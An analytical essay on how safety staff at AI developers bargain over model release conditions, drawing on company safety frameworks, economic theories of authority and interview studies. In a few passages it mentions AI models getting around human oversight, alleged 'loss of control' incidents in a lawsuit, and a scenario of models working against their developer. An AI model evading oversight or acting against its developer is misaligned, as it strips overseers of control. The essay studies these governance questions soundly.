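# What safety staff inside AI companies can win, and the limits of negotiated release conditions

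## Who the insiders are, what they ask for and how a release is decided

Safety staff are employees of an AI developer whose job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of its models. Some test models before release, for instance to learn whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Some study how to make models follow human intentions. Others work on the product after launch. OpenAI (2025), for example, in an update on its voluntary commitments, described platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against abuse and share what they learn with the other safety teams.

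These insiders usually do not decide whether a model is released, so they have to persuade those who do. Product teams have customers waiting and rivals to watch. Executives set the budgets and make the final decision. A board of directors can overrule the executives but depends on them for much of its information. Investors take no part in the decision, but executives answer to them, and now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its executives can see investors' reactions in the share price every day. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the shares fell below their IPO price in premarket trading on 24 November 2026. On the same day, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for the news site Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the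 companies' newest internal models. A chief executive would notice the timing, although it does not show that one event caused the other.

Mills drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who did not all want the same thing. Some thought researchers could still solve the problem of controlling the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to limit future frontier models (the most capable ones) to internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff and systems. Safety staff can also make much smaller requests, such as a few more days of testing, a meeting before anyone sets the launch date, more computing power, or access for an outside evaluator.

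### From training run to launch

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "deployment decision protocol" for the process that settles whether, how and under what conditions a company makes an AI system available. OpenAI has published one in enough detail to follow a model through it. It appears in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework, meaning its published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, still refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for how it governs deployment.

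Safety staff can already act during training, the first stage. If their forecasts suggest that a model may pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI commits to assessing an intermediate version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls this ideal an aspiration for now.

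OpenAI then runs automated capability tests, having set in advance which scores count as warnings. The testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its strongest settings, to find out what a determined abuser could get out of it. The company treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the ability. Safety staff probably have more discretion at this stage than at any later one, because they choose the tests and decide how hard to push the model.

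The results go into a written Capabilities Report for OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" with outside experts, laboratory studies or independent evaluators. The two thresholds are High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability creates a new route to such harm, without ready precedent, and needs safeguards even during development.

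For a model over a threshold, staff then compile a Safeguards Report. It sets out how the harm could occur, the protections against each route, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information. Including those limitations matters to a worried employee because it records doubts in writing before the decision. The advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. It is instructed to keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

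The chief executive, or a designee, accepts the remaining risk and makes the go or no-go decision. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and may decide without the group's participation; the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgement.

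OpenAI's board, which sits above the executives, has a committee for safety decisions. The company made the committee an independent oversight body in September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the full board can reverse those decisions. This gives safety staff a second audience, but only if somebody tells the directors there was a dispute. At launch, OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for going ahead. Employees can request a summary of the results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the rules.

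Other companies follow a similar sequence with different people in the key roles. At Amazon, the testing team reports any model that exceeds a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then decides whether to go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded comparison of company rules, gave Amazon 10% for designating people to advise and challenge management. The comparison found reviews by several parties in Amazon's text, but no clear mention of anyone assigned to object.

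A model's public launch may come late in its working life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage before external deployment. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck recalls that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months.

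Fewer rules apply during this period. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers agents used only by its own staff if they substantially advance the capability frontier, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. If safety staff win a promise about "release", it may therefore take effect only after the company has relied on the model for months. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

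### Six concessions, from weakest to strongest

Safety staff can obtain six kinds of concessions at these steps. The table orders them by how much they restrict the executives who grant them. The examples are illustrative.

| Concession | What safety staff get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sight of results, plans or decisions | Any employee may read a summary of a model's test results |
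| Consultation duty | A hearing before the decision, with no obligation on anyone to follow their advice | The head of product must meet the testing team before setting a launch date |
| Review right | A right to examine a model or product before release and to give a recorded recommendation | Reviewers try the finished model and enter "not yet" in the file |
| Release condition | A requirement that the company must meet before it releases a model or widens its use | No launch until a filter blocks 99% of a fixed set of weapons questions |
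| Guaranteed resources | People, money or computing power that executives cannot withdraw at will | Safety research receives a tenth of the company's computing power for two years |
| Stop power | Authority to halt a release or training run that the people who want it cannot override | The head of safety refuses, and the chief executive cannot reverse the refusal |

Guaranteed resources rank high here because they outlast any single decision and because the weaker concessions depend on them. A right to review a model, for example, is of little use to a team with three people and no machines to run it on. The ranking is debatable, since a budget cannot stop a launch.

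Labels can also make an arrangement look stronger than it is. OpenAI's leadership may decide without the company's advisory group, so on a strict reading the group isn't guaranteed even a hearing, though it appears to hold a review right. The rule that a High-capability model must have sufficient safeguards before deployment is a release condition, but it has an escape clause, which is wording that lets a company drop or weaken a commitment in stated circumstances. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. The company's own limits require it to confirm the rival's release rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

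### Four questions to ask of any concession

Because much depends on how a concession is worded, it helps to ask what triggers it, who decides whether the company has met it, who can see a breach, and what follows from a breach.

For example, a testing team might negotiate a release condition of "two weeks of testing before launch".

The trigger is "launch", which could mean the public release, a preview for ten large customers, or the day the company's own engineers start using the model. It also may or may not include updates. OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates when they bring "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability, and lets the advisory group decide ambiguous cases.

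Someone then has to decide when the two weeks are over. A product manager could count from the day the testers first received any version, even if engineers kept changing the model until the last evening. A head of testing would count from the day the final version arrived. Neither way of counting guarantees good tests. Anthropic's log of changes to its safety framework (2026) includes an October 2024 review in which the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason in steps. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. But a team could test that way for two weeks and still meet the invented condition.

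The testers would notice a breach, but colleagues in other departments might not, and the public would have no dates to compare. Outsiders know of one small breach because Anthropic disclosed it in the same review. The company had promised evaluations every three months and completed one round three days late.

Anthropic said the delay had improved the quality of the tests and judged that it had posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The explanation is plausible, and the delay was only three days. Still, the company that missed the deadline also decided how much the delay mattered and set the longer deadline. The invented condition has no stated consequence, so after a breach the launch would presumably stand and the testers could only complain.

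A version that answers all four questions is easy to write. It could say that nobody outside the testing team, including the company's engineers, may use a new or updated model until the head of testing confirms in writing that the team has had the final version for fourteen days. All safety staff and the board could read the confirmation. If the company allowed others to use the model without that confirmation, it would have to withdraw the model until the fourteen days had passed. Getting the company to agree to this version would be much harder, because every added clause requires somebody on its side to give up something they want. Even if the company agreed, somebody would still need the authority to order the withdrawal.

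### Why executives listen at all

Safety staff have five main sources of influence.

- Scarce skills: the company cannot quickly replace people who understand its most advanced models.
- Knowledge: staff learn before outsiders do which tests a model failed and which repairs might work.
- The threat to leave: a departure costs the company time and may hand a rival, or a new firm, the person's expertise.
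- Reputation: an employee who speaks in public can damage the company's standing with customers, recruits and legislators.
- Legal rights: employees can take a complaint to a regulator, and the law or company policy may protect them from retaliation when they do.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that AI employees have a great deal of leverage. An AI technologist once told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, and standout researchers were receiving pay packages of $5 million or more a year. The commentary suggests that such employees could press for a board seat or a formal council to advise executives. It also acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that leaders control the budgets that training requires.

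The argument also implies a limit on safety staff's leverage. The scarce people are those who can extend what models do, and many safety staff do other work. These staff have the full leverage that scarcity gives only when the model builders side with them, and the builders may have other goals. In one of the commentary's own examples, employees threatened to leave en masse and won the return of a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

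Buck guesses that, for someone as well connected as he is, access to one company's private information is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Companies limit what departments share with each other, and he estimates that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the knowledge gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive. He is unsure of these figures and would like someone to run a proper survey. If he is roughly right, safety staff know much more than the public but a good deal less than the chief executive they are trying to persuade.

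People in the field disagree about threatening to leave, because anyone who carries out the threat gives up whatever influence they still have. *Ten people on the inside* argues for keeping some safety staff even at a careless company, because ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk it poses, even on a minimal budget. One reader replied, in *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, that this far overestimates the influence and resources such staff would have at a developer in a hurry. The reader's impression was that only one or two safety employees had ever quit a leading company to protest against poor safety policies, and that none of them had thought staying was viable. The disagreement is about whether executives under pressure would let the ten people keep their time and computers.

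### What reaches the public and what stays inside

The evidence on how often safety staff prevail is skewed toward their losses. Employees who lose an argument have a reason to call a reporter, but those who win still have to work with the losing side and so have good reason to keep quiet.

The Axios report is leaked evidence. It draws on more than two dozen sources, so Mills is unlikely to have just repeated one person's grudge. But she names none of them, some may work outside the two companies, and a reader cannot tell how many have safety jobs. The IBTimes UK article repeats the same testimony and adds politicians' reactions, so it is not a separate source for the insiders' claims.

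Companies also choose what to disclose, and they tend to choose examples of their own caution. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to allow for more security. The delay may well have been a victory for safety staff, but the spokesperson did not say who asked for it, or what else they asked for and did not get.

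Lawsuits and company announcements differ in the same way, and both can be true, because plaintiffs look for failures and defendants publicise remedies. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the suit alongside OpenAI's announcement that it would give four independent evaluators "deep access" to its internal systems.

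Prevented releases are the hardest to see, because a company doesn't need to publish a launch report for a model it never releases. As a hypothetical example of how this can distort the public's view, suppose that safety staff at one company raise 20 objections in a year and win 12 of them. Half of the eight defeats leak, and the company publicises one of the victories. The public then knows of five disputes, four of which staff lost, so the failure rate appears to be 80% when it is actually 40%. If the company publicised more victories and employees were too afraid to leak defeats, the public would underestimate the failure rate instead.

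Private conversations don't solve this problem. Buck says that the company researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of, while other researchers occasionally volunteer information that seems to be a real leak. So an outsider with excellent contacts may hear less about safety disputes from safety staff than from other researchers at the company.

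Written records would help more. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic's Risk Reports give the company's reasoning when it decides to go ahead. OpenAI promises to document its advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally and to publish the reasons for a deployment. It makes no general promise to publish the group's recommendation, so if the chief executive overruled the advisers, the public might learn only why the model was released.

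## What theories of bargaining and authority predict

Companies keep so many safety disputes private that it helps to know what to expect in them. Economists and sociologists have long studied employees who know something important, want their organisation to act on it, and do not have the final say. Their theories suggest which circumstances should help safety staff and which should hurt them, but not how often the staff win. None of these theories was developed specifically for AI developers.

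### When a threat to leave strengthens a complaint

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) distinguished two ways members can respond to an organisation that has gone wrong. They can leave (exit) or stay and press for change (voice). Loyal members are more likely to choose voice.

The possibility of exit has two opposite effects on voice. A manager who knows an engineer has another job offer has more reason to listen to the engineer's complaint. But the offer also makes it easier for the engineer to leave without complaining.

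A safety researcher's threat to leave therefore works only if the company would lose something when she left, and its executives believe that she will go if they refuse and stay if they give way. If she has already decided to leave, they gain nothing by conceding. The threat also fails if she is so loyal that the executives know she will stay even after losing the argument.

Carrying out the threat can also hurt the colleagues who remain. Hirschman described cases, including Nigeria's railways and public schools, in which exit brought no improvement and voice was "fatally weakened" because the most quality-conscious customers or most valuable members had left. A safety team could decline in the same way if its most worried and most employable members left first.

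Hirschman thought, however, that people who leave conspicuously, hoping to influence those they reject, come closer to voice than people who leave and lose interest. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* counted around six people who publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. They could still criticise the company afterwards, but only as outsiders without access to the next model's test results.

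Hirschman also discussed the argument that a disadvantaged group loses collective strength when its most promising members rise one at a time. An AI company could similarly weaken its safety staff, even unintentionally, by promoting the most persuasive critic among them without changing the team's powers. A demand from the whole team would be harder to settle with a promotion, but it is also harder to organise.

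### The right to decide and control over the decision

Under OpenAI's published procedure, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why the chief executive's own preference need not prevail. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority may approve whatever a subordinate proposes, because the subordinate knows more and the boss might choose something worse alone.

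In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which look identical at first. Each of them spends effort on finding out what the projects would bring. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project that is best for her. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If both fail, they do nothing, because a blind choice could turn out very badly. The subordinate's proposal therefore settles the matter with probability

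(1 − E) × e

Suppose a chief executive has a 60% chance of understanding a release decision on her own, and the safety team has an 80% chance. The team then has real authority 32% of the time (0.4 × 0.8). If the chief executive hires her own advisers and her chance rises to 80%, the team has real authority only 16% of the time, even though the rules have not changed.

The formula understates how often staff get what they want, because the boss may want the same thing. In the simplest version of the model only two projects are worth considering, and Aghion and Tirole write α for the chance that both people prefer the same one. An informed boss then picks the staff's favourite with probability α anyway. The staff's total chance of getting their favourite is

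E × α + (1 − E) × e

With the original figures, this comes to 62% when α is 0.5 and 38% when α is 0.1. An outsider who counted cautious decisions could not tell those in which the staff prevailed from those in which the chief executive already agreed with them.

Shared goals also affect how hard each side works. The boss investigates until the marginal cost of her effort equals (1 − αe)B, where B is her gain from her favourite project. The subordinate investigates until the marginal cost of his effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is his gain from his own favourite. So a boss who trusts her staff less investigates more, and staff who expect her to overrule them investigate less. If an executive distrusts the safety team from the start, the team may therefore have less to tell her.

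The model needs adjusting before it fits an AI release. Its default when nobody learns anything is to do nothing, whereas a company with a scheduled launch will probably launch. The boss's automatic approval also depends on Aghion and Tirole's assumption, stated in a footnote, that even a project she would not have chosen is no worse for her than no project. If one of the options would lose her money, she can refuse to sign until the subordinate has ruled that option out. A safety team that asks for a delay should therefore expect to have to prove its case, because the chief executive knows that a delay is expensive. A product team that proposes a launch should find approval easier to get.

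Time pressure probably widens this gap. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss facing an urgent decision looks into it only briefly and is more likely to approve the proposal she is given. In a race with a rival, that proposal will often be the product team's.

Their model also predicts that a boss will give away decisions that matter little to her and a lot to the subordinate. Safety staff should then find it fairly easy to win control over the design of their own tests and much harder to win control over the date of a major launch. Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate can act without prior approval, and the boss can overrule him but loses something by doing so. She lets his decision stand when little is at stake and overrules him when she would gain more than she would lose. A head of safety who could pause releases on these terms could expect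 to keep that power for minor products and lose it for the flagship, unless something made the loss from overruling a pause extremely large.

A weak position may also discourage staff from speaking early. In the model, a tester with a hunch that would help the boss investigate gains from sharing it only if their goals are close enough, because a better-informed boss is also better able to overrule him. When goals differ sharply, a subordinate with a decision right of his own communicates more than one without. This result may not carry over well to safety staff, because the model holds the boss's preferences fixed, and safety staff often share evidence because they hope to change the boss's mind.

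Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, but they warn that subordinates who expect to be overruled censor themselves. If a chief executive has never overruled her safety advisers, she may respect them, or they may have stopped recommending anything she would reject.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

A chief executive might promise to leave the decision to the head of safety. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a contract cannot make such a promise binding inside an organisation, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. They later described delegation within organisations as "necessarily informal" in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*. The delegation can still last if the promise is self-enforcing, meaning that the boss would lose more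 in future dealings by breaking it than she would gain today. Economists call this a relational contract.

In Aghion and Tirole's account, however, a contract, a corporate charter, custom or the law can give a subordinate the right to make a particular decision, and that right may be irrevocable. Safety staff have such a right only if somebody could make the chief executive respect it when she wants to ignore it. If she grants them the power to stop a release and can withdraw it, they have a relational contract, however the document describes that power.

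An outsider can enforce a promise only if it can assess the evidence. Contract theorists distinguish what the two parties can observe from what a third party, such as a court or an arbitrator, can verify. Suppose a company promises "adequate" testing before release. The testers and the chief executive may both know that the tests were shallow, but if the chief executive calls them adequate, an arbitrator might be unable to tell who is right without repeating them. If both sides foresee this, the chief executive has little to fear from breaking the promise, and staff should give up less to obtain it.

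Both sides therefore have a reason to write conditions that leave a record, such as a date, a signature or a score on a fixed set of questions. For instance, an arbitrator could use access logs to check whether testing lasted fourteen days, but not how hard the testers tried. Even a condition that could be verified may go unchecked if no outsider is allowed to see the logs.

Sociologists offer a different reason to doubt formal rules. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) describe how organisations adopt structures that their surroundings expect of them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources and improve the organisation's chances of survival, whether or not they help with the work. According to the paper, such organisations reduce internal coordination and control to maintain their legitimacy, and their formal structures become "decoupled" from each other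 and from people's daily work.

In an AI company this could happen without anyone intending to deceive. Customers and legislators expect a responsible developer to have a safety committee, so the company sets one up. Outsiders can see that the committee exists but not what it changes. Engineers still have a launch to complete, and they learn which of the committee's requests they can safely postpone, even though its charter stays the same. A close inspection would expose the gap between the charter and what engineers do, so senior managers are slow to order one.

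The theory allows that some safety committees have influence, but it gives a reason not to treat a committee's existence as evidence of that influence. Better evidence would be a launch that went differently because of the committee. A rule adopted for show may become useful later, when an employee quotes it in a dispute and executives would be embarrassed to disown it.

### An invented negotiation over a launch date

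Suppose safety staff at a company want more time to test a model, and each week of delay costs the company $50 million. The chief executive expects that if she refuses, there is a 25% chance that key people will resign, which would cost $200 million. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of $50 million, so she should be willing to concede up to one week.

The general rule is to divide the total expected cost of refusing by the cost of a week. The table shows the result for two changes in circumstances, each considered separately.

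| Situation | Cost of a week's delay | Expected cost of refusing | Longest delay worth conceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dispute | $50m | 25% of $200m = $50m | 1 week |
| A rival launches | $100m | $50m | Half a week |
| Refusal also brings a 10% chance of a $1.5bn penalty | $50m | $50m + $150m = $200m | 4 weeks |

In this example, the rival's launch halves the concession the staff can win, even though the model is just as dangerous and they are just as willing to resign. The possible penalty, which could come from a court, a regulator or a customer's contract, quadruples the concession without the staff gaining any new skills. A modest chance of outside punishment therefore adds three times as much to what the staff can win as their own threat to leave.

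The penalty has this effect only if somebody can prove the breach. If poor records cut the chance of punishment from 10% to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $75 million and the longest concession falls from four weeks to two and a half. Staff might therefore do better to bargain for good records than for an extra week.

These figures are the most the chief executive would concede. She would rather concede nothing, the staff do not know her limit, and the two sides may settle anywhere below it. If the staff insist on two weeks in the original dispute, she refuses and accepts the risk of resignations. If the resignations then happen, the people whose threat to leave mattered to her are gone, and she could expect to lose almost nothing by refusing in the next dispute.

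The example also assumes that the chief executive cares about safety only when other people penalize her for neglecting it. Real executives can change their minds. If a test result convinced her that the model had a 2% chance of causing a $5 billion accident, and that two more weeks of work would prevent it, the delay would save her an expected $100 million. That would exactly cover the cost of the two weeks, without counting any losses from resignations. She might also want to avoid harming people whatever it cost the company, and a calculation in dollars would then misdescribe her motives.

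Repeated dealings also change the result. Suppose that the chief executive promises the testers a week and could save $50 million by breaking her word. The testers would then withdraw informal help, such as early warnings and late-night repairs, worth $15 million on each later release. She keeps the promise if four more releases lie ahead, because breaking it would cost her $60 million, but breaks it if there are only three, because the cost falls to $45 million. (This ignores that people usually value later money less.) Such a promise is weakest when one side thinks the relationship is about to end, or when a single launch is worth more than all the cooperation that could follow it. A company that believed its next model would decide the race might be in that position.

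### What staff can buy with limited influence

The hypothetical staff asked for time, but they could have used their $50 million of influence in other ways. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay by Buck Shlegeris, treats the developer as willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can try to increase that amount or find techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

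In Shlegeris's clearest case of influence, a company negotiates with employees who can threaten to quit. The company agrees to changes up to a fixed total cost, and the staff choose the ones they believe reduce risk the most for their cost. If five monitoring tools at $10 million each would reduce risk more than a week's delay would, the staff should ask for the tools. Shlegeris also thinks that employees are fairly well placed to choose sensible requests and check compliance, because they work there. That solves part of the verification problem, but an employee who detects a breach still needs some way to punish it.

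The model stops working when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. If executives want to calm employees who have not thought much about the risks, they will choose the measures that calm the most people at the lowest cost. Outside assessors must focus on points they can justify to their own audience. Redwood Research argues that in such cases staff should also ask how easy a request is to understand and verify, and who already likes it. A measure that provides less safety for its cost may be the better request if the company will carry it out. The essay warns that a company's wish to look careful can be "siphoned off into safety theater", which is close to what Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict.

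*Ten people on the inside*, also by Shlegeris, considers staff with very little influence. The company in his scenario pays lip service to AI risk but does not take seriously the danger that its models might work against it. Ten employees do, but the most they can manage is to make it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. Their measures have to use few resources, and he sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures must also demand almost nothing from colleagues, who would otherwise have the measures removed. The ten can build something complicated as long as the complexity stays inside their own team.

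A commenter whom other participants call Rohin agreed with the reader who thought Shlegeris overrates such staff. He argued that almost every useful measure affects other people's workflows, because production systems are complicated and even asking another team for information takes that team's time. He made an exception for reviewing records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, which he thought would inconvenience people only a little.

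The commenters also disagreed about how much computing power the team could get. A participant who had argued for the 3% figure reasoned that ten people among 1,000 researchers would suggest 1%, and that the team could get more because some of its requests would obviously be reasonable. Rohin also began at 1% but lowered it to perhaps 0.3%, because the company would value the team's work less than other research. He thought the team could still do useful safety work with 0.3%, and he was more worried about who the ten people would be. A well-chosen group might achieve something, but ten randomly selected safety researchers probably would not. In another reply, a commenter agreed that at least some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

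Nobody in the exchange had data on actual teams, so it shows only what informed people find plausible. The objection about workflow seems the strongest, because it applies even to a team with generous resources. A measure that uses none of the safety team's resources may still take up an hour of every engineer's week, and the engineers will complain to the same executives. Shlegeris has since moved somewhat from his original position. In the Redwood Research essay he still considers it reasonably likely that a few insiders using techniques that need few resources will matter, but he describes himself as "less into this theory of change" and more interested in pushing companies to accept larger sacrifices.

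### Whether safety-minded people should take these jobs

Even if safety staff have little influence over executives, a worried researcher may still have reason to join an AI company. *Ten people on the inside* recommends "exportable research", meaning safety work done at one organisation that another can adopt. In a scenario where one careless company leads the field, it suggests that more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritise such work over reducing the risks of their own products. A researcher at one of those companies could then do some good without changing any of her employer's decisions.

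Other supporters argue that researchers who build more capable models will take the risks more seriously if they have lunch with a worried colleague every day. Insiders can also record their concerns in writing, report serious misconduct, and be in place if the company's internal politics change. These benefits are hard to measure, and some depend on the insider eventually doing something uncomfortable. One critic considers this the central issue and doubts that employees who have not yet resisted a dangerous project ever will.

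Opponents argue that safety staff lend a company legitimacy, which can help it attract idealistic engineers and persuade legislators that strict rules are unnecessary, even if the staff never alter a release. Meyer and Rowan's theory that a structure can bring an organisation legitimacy without changing its work gives this objection some support. The staff may be entirely sincere, and their sincerity would make them more useful for gaining legitimacy.

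The other main objection is that working at these companies may speed up AI development. Many jobs there make the models more capable or easier to sell, and critics complain that career advisers have recommended product and engineering posts to people who wanted to reduce risk. Faster progress at one company may also push its rivals to hurry. The Redwood Research essay offers a partial reply: if a developer is reasonable and merely short of time, extra capability can lead it to spend more on safety, because a comfortable lead gives it time to be careful. Shlegeris adds that this effect is weaker than it looks, since advances spread to competitors through products, hiring and conversation.

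How much a safety employee adds depends largely on the particular job and on who else would do it. One reply to *Ten people on the inside* generally advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on the person's skills. It makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people would already try to implement reasonable safety techniques and one more would add much less. By this reasoning, an additional safety employee can contribute most at a careless company, but executives there are also least likely to listen, and the company has the most to gain from appearing careful.

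## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

If the theories of bargaining are right, safety staff will find it easier to control their own tests than a launch date, and those who ask for a delay will have to prove their case. Five studies, with 123 interviews in total, are relevant to these predictions. Most interviewees worked on AI ethics, which many companies call responsible AI. They looked for bias, privacy violations, misinformation and other harms in commercial products, so they were safety staff in a broad sense. None of the researchers set out to sample the teams that test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

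### The people the researchers reached

The oldest interviews date from late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked which company structures helped or hindered responsible-AI work. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied how ethics staff try to get product teams to act. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, examined whether the work of ethics staff changes products. Two studies looked beyond ethics staff. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about their own ethical concerns, and Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied product managers, who plan a product and coordinate the people building it.

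| Study | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people in 19 organisations, 21 of them in the US | Interviews, followed by a conference workshop |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff | Interviews, plus about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars |
| Widder and colleagues | Software engineers on five continents | 21 interviews and a survey of 115 people |
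| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 US ethics staff at 8 technology companies | Interviews from February to July 2023 |
| Smith and colleagues | Product managers and people in related jobs | 25 interviews in the US and an international survey of 303 people |

All five studies rely on volunteers describing their own work. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with the most serious disputes may therefore be missing, as may contented people who saw nothing to report. At least four of the teams also asked participants to recommend others, which tends to bring in like-minded colleagues.

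### Who decides, and who thinks they decide

At the eight companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, product teams made the final decision. One scientist joined a major launch three months before the release date and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Product teams sometimes gave way. In one dispute over a generative AI product, ethics staff wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it found the feature exciting and easy to sell, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

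Ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a launch, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that bosses delegate the decisions that matter least to them.

Nobody in these studies counted how often ethics staff changed a product. When Ahlawat and colleagues asked participants about final decisions, they often admitted that they had little insight into them. The paper recommends that companies keep such a count, for example by recording how often an update exceeds a bias threshold and is approved anyway. The nearest figure comes from an earlier survey cited by Ali and colleagues, in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The figure doesn't show how many of each auditor's recommendations went unimplemented.

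The product managers who spoke to Smith and colleagues saw themselves as guardrails who upheld standards set by people above them, whereas engineers and ethics staff tend to treat them as gatekeepers who can approve or block a change. Many of the managers assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethical questions. One manager, describing the layers of approval before a launch, said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this."

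The two accounts are compatible. A product manager can refuse to spend engineers' time on a repair and still be unable to move a date that executives have chosen. Safety staff may therefore need to convince the product manager, but that may not be enough. This also creates a risk that everyone leaves the question to someone more senior, and that the executive at the top takes their silence to mean nobody objects.

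### How requests stall

In interviews by Ali and colleagues, ethics staff reported that product teams often consulted them too late, after training a model and shortly before deploying it. By then, a recommendation to collect different training data would mean redoing months of work. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues therefore concentrated on fixes that a team could still make at the end. Such fixes can be crude. Before public demonstrations of new products, one company introduced a list of blocked terms across all its systems, which broke some of the systems. Some product teams also kept their release dates secret, which made it even harder for ethics staff to plan ahead.

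The way companies measure success makes product teams reluctant to wait. Many companies use a "North Star" metric, a single figure such as revenue or monthly users that every team tries to raise. Dave, an ethics worker (the researchers changed all names), told Ali and colleagues he had been advised early on that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a North Star metric would change everything. In 2019, staff told Rakova and colleagues that they had to express their work in clicks, new users or customer losses. In newer interviews, a product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on shipping products, so anyone who stopped a launch without offering a way forward was also blocking a colleague's promotion.

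Under these metrics, the person who objects also bears the burden of proof. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to look for evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He told Ali and colleagues that he never saw such strong evidence, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement. Objectors may also lack proper access to the product. At one company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, ethics staff could not use the normal technical channel to test the version that users would receive, so they wrote their own programs to collect its output.

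Frontier developers may have reduced this problem a little. Engineers who tried fairness tools used to ask ethics staff what score they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer. OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to decide in advance which test scores count as warnings, so a tester with a bad result can cite a threshold the company has already set. Whether the safeguards are sufficient is still a matter of judgement, and a tester who questions them could face much the same demand for proof as James did.

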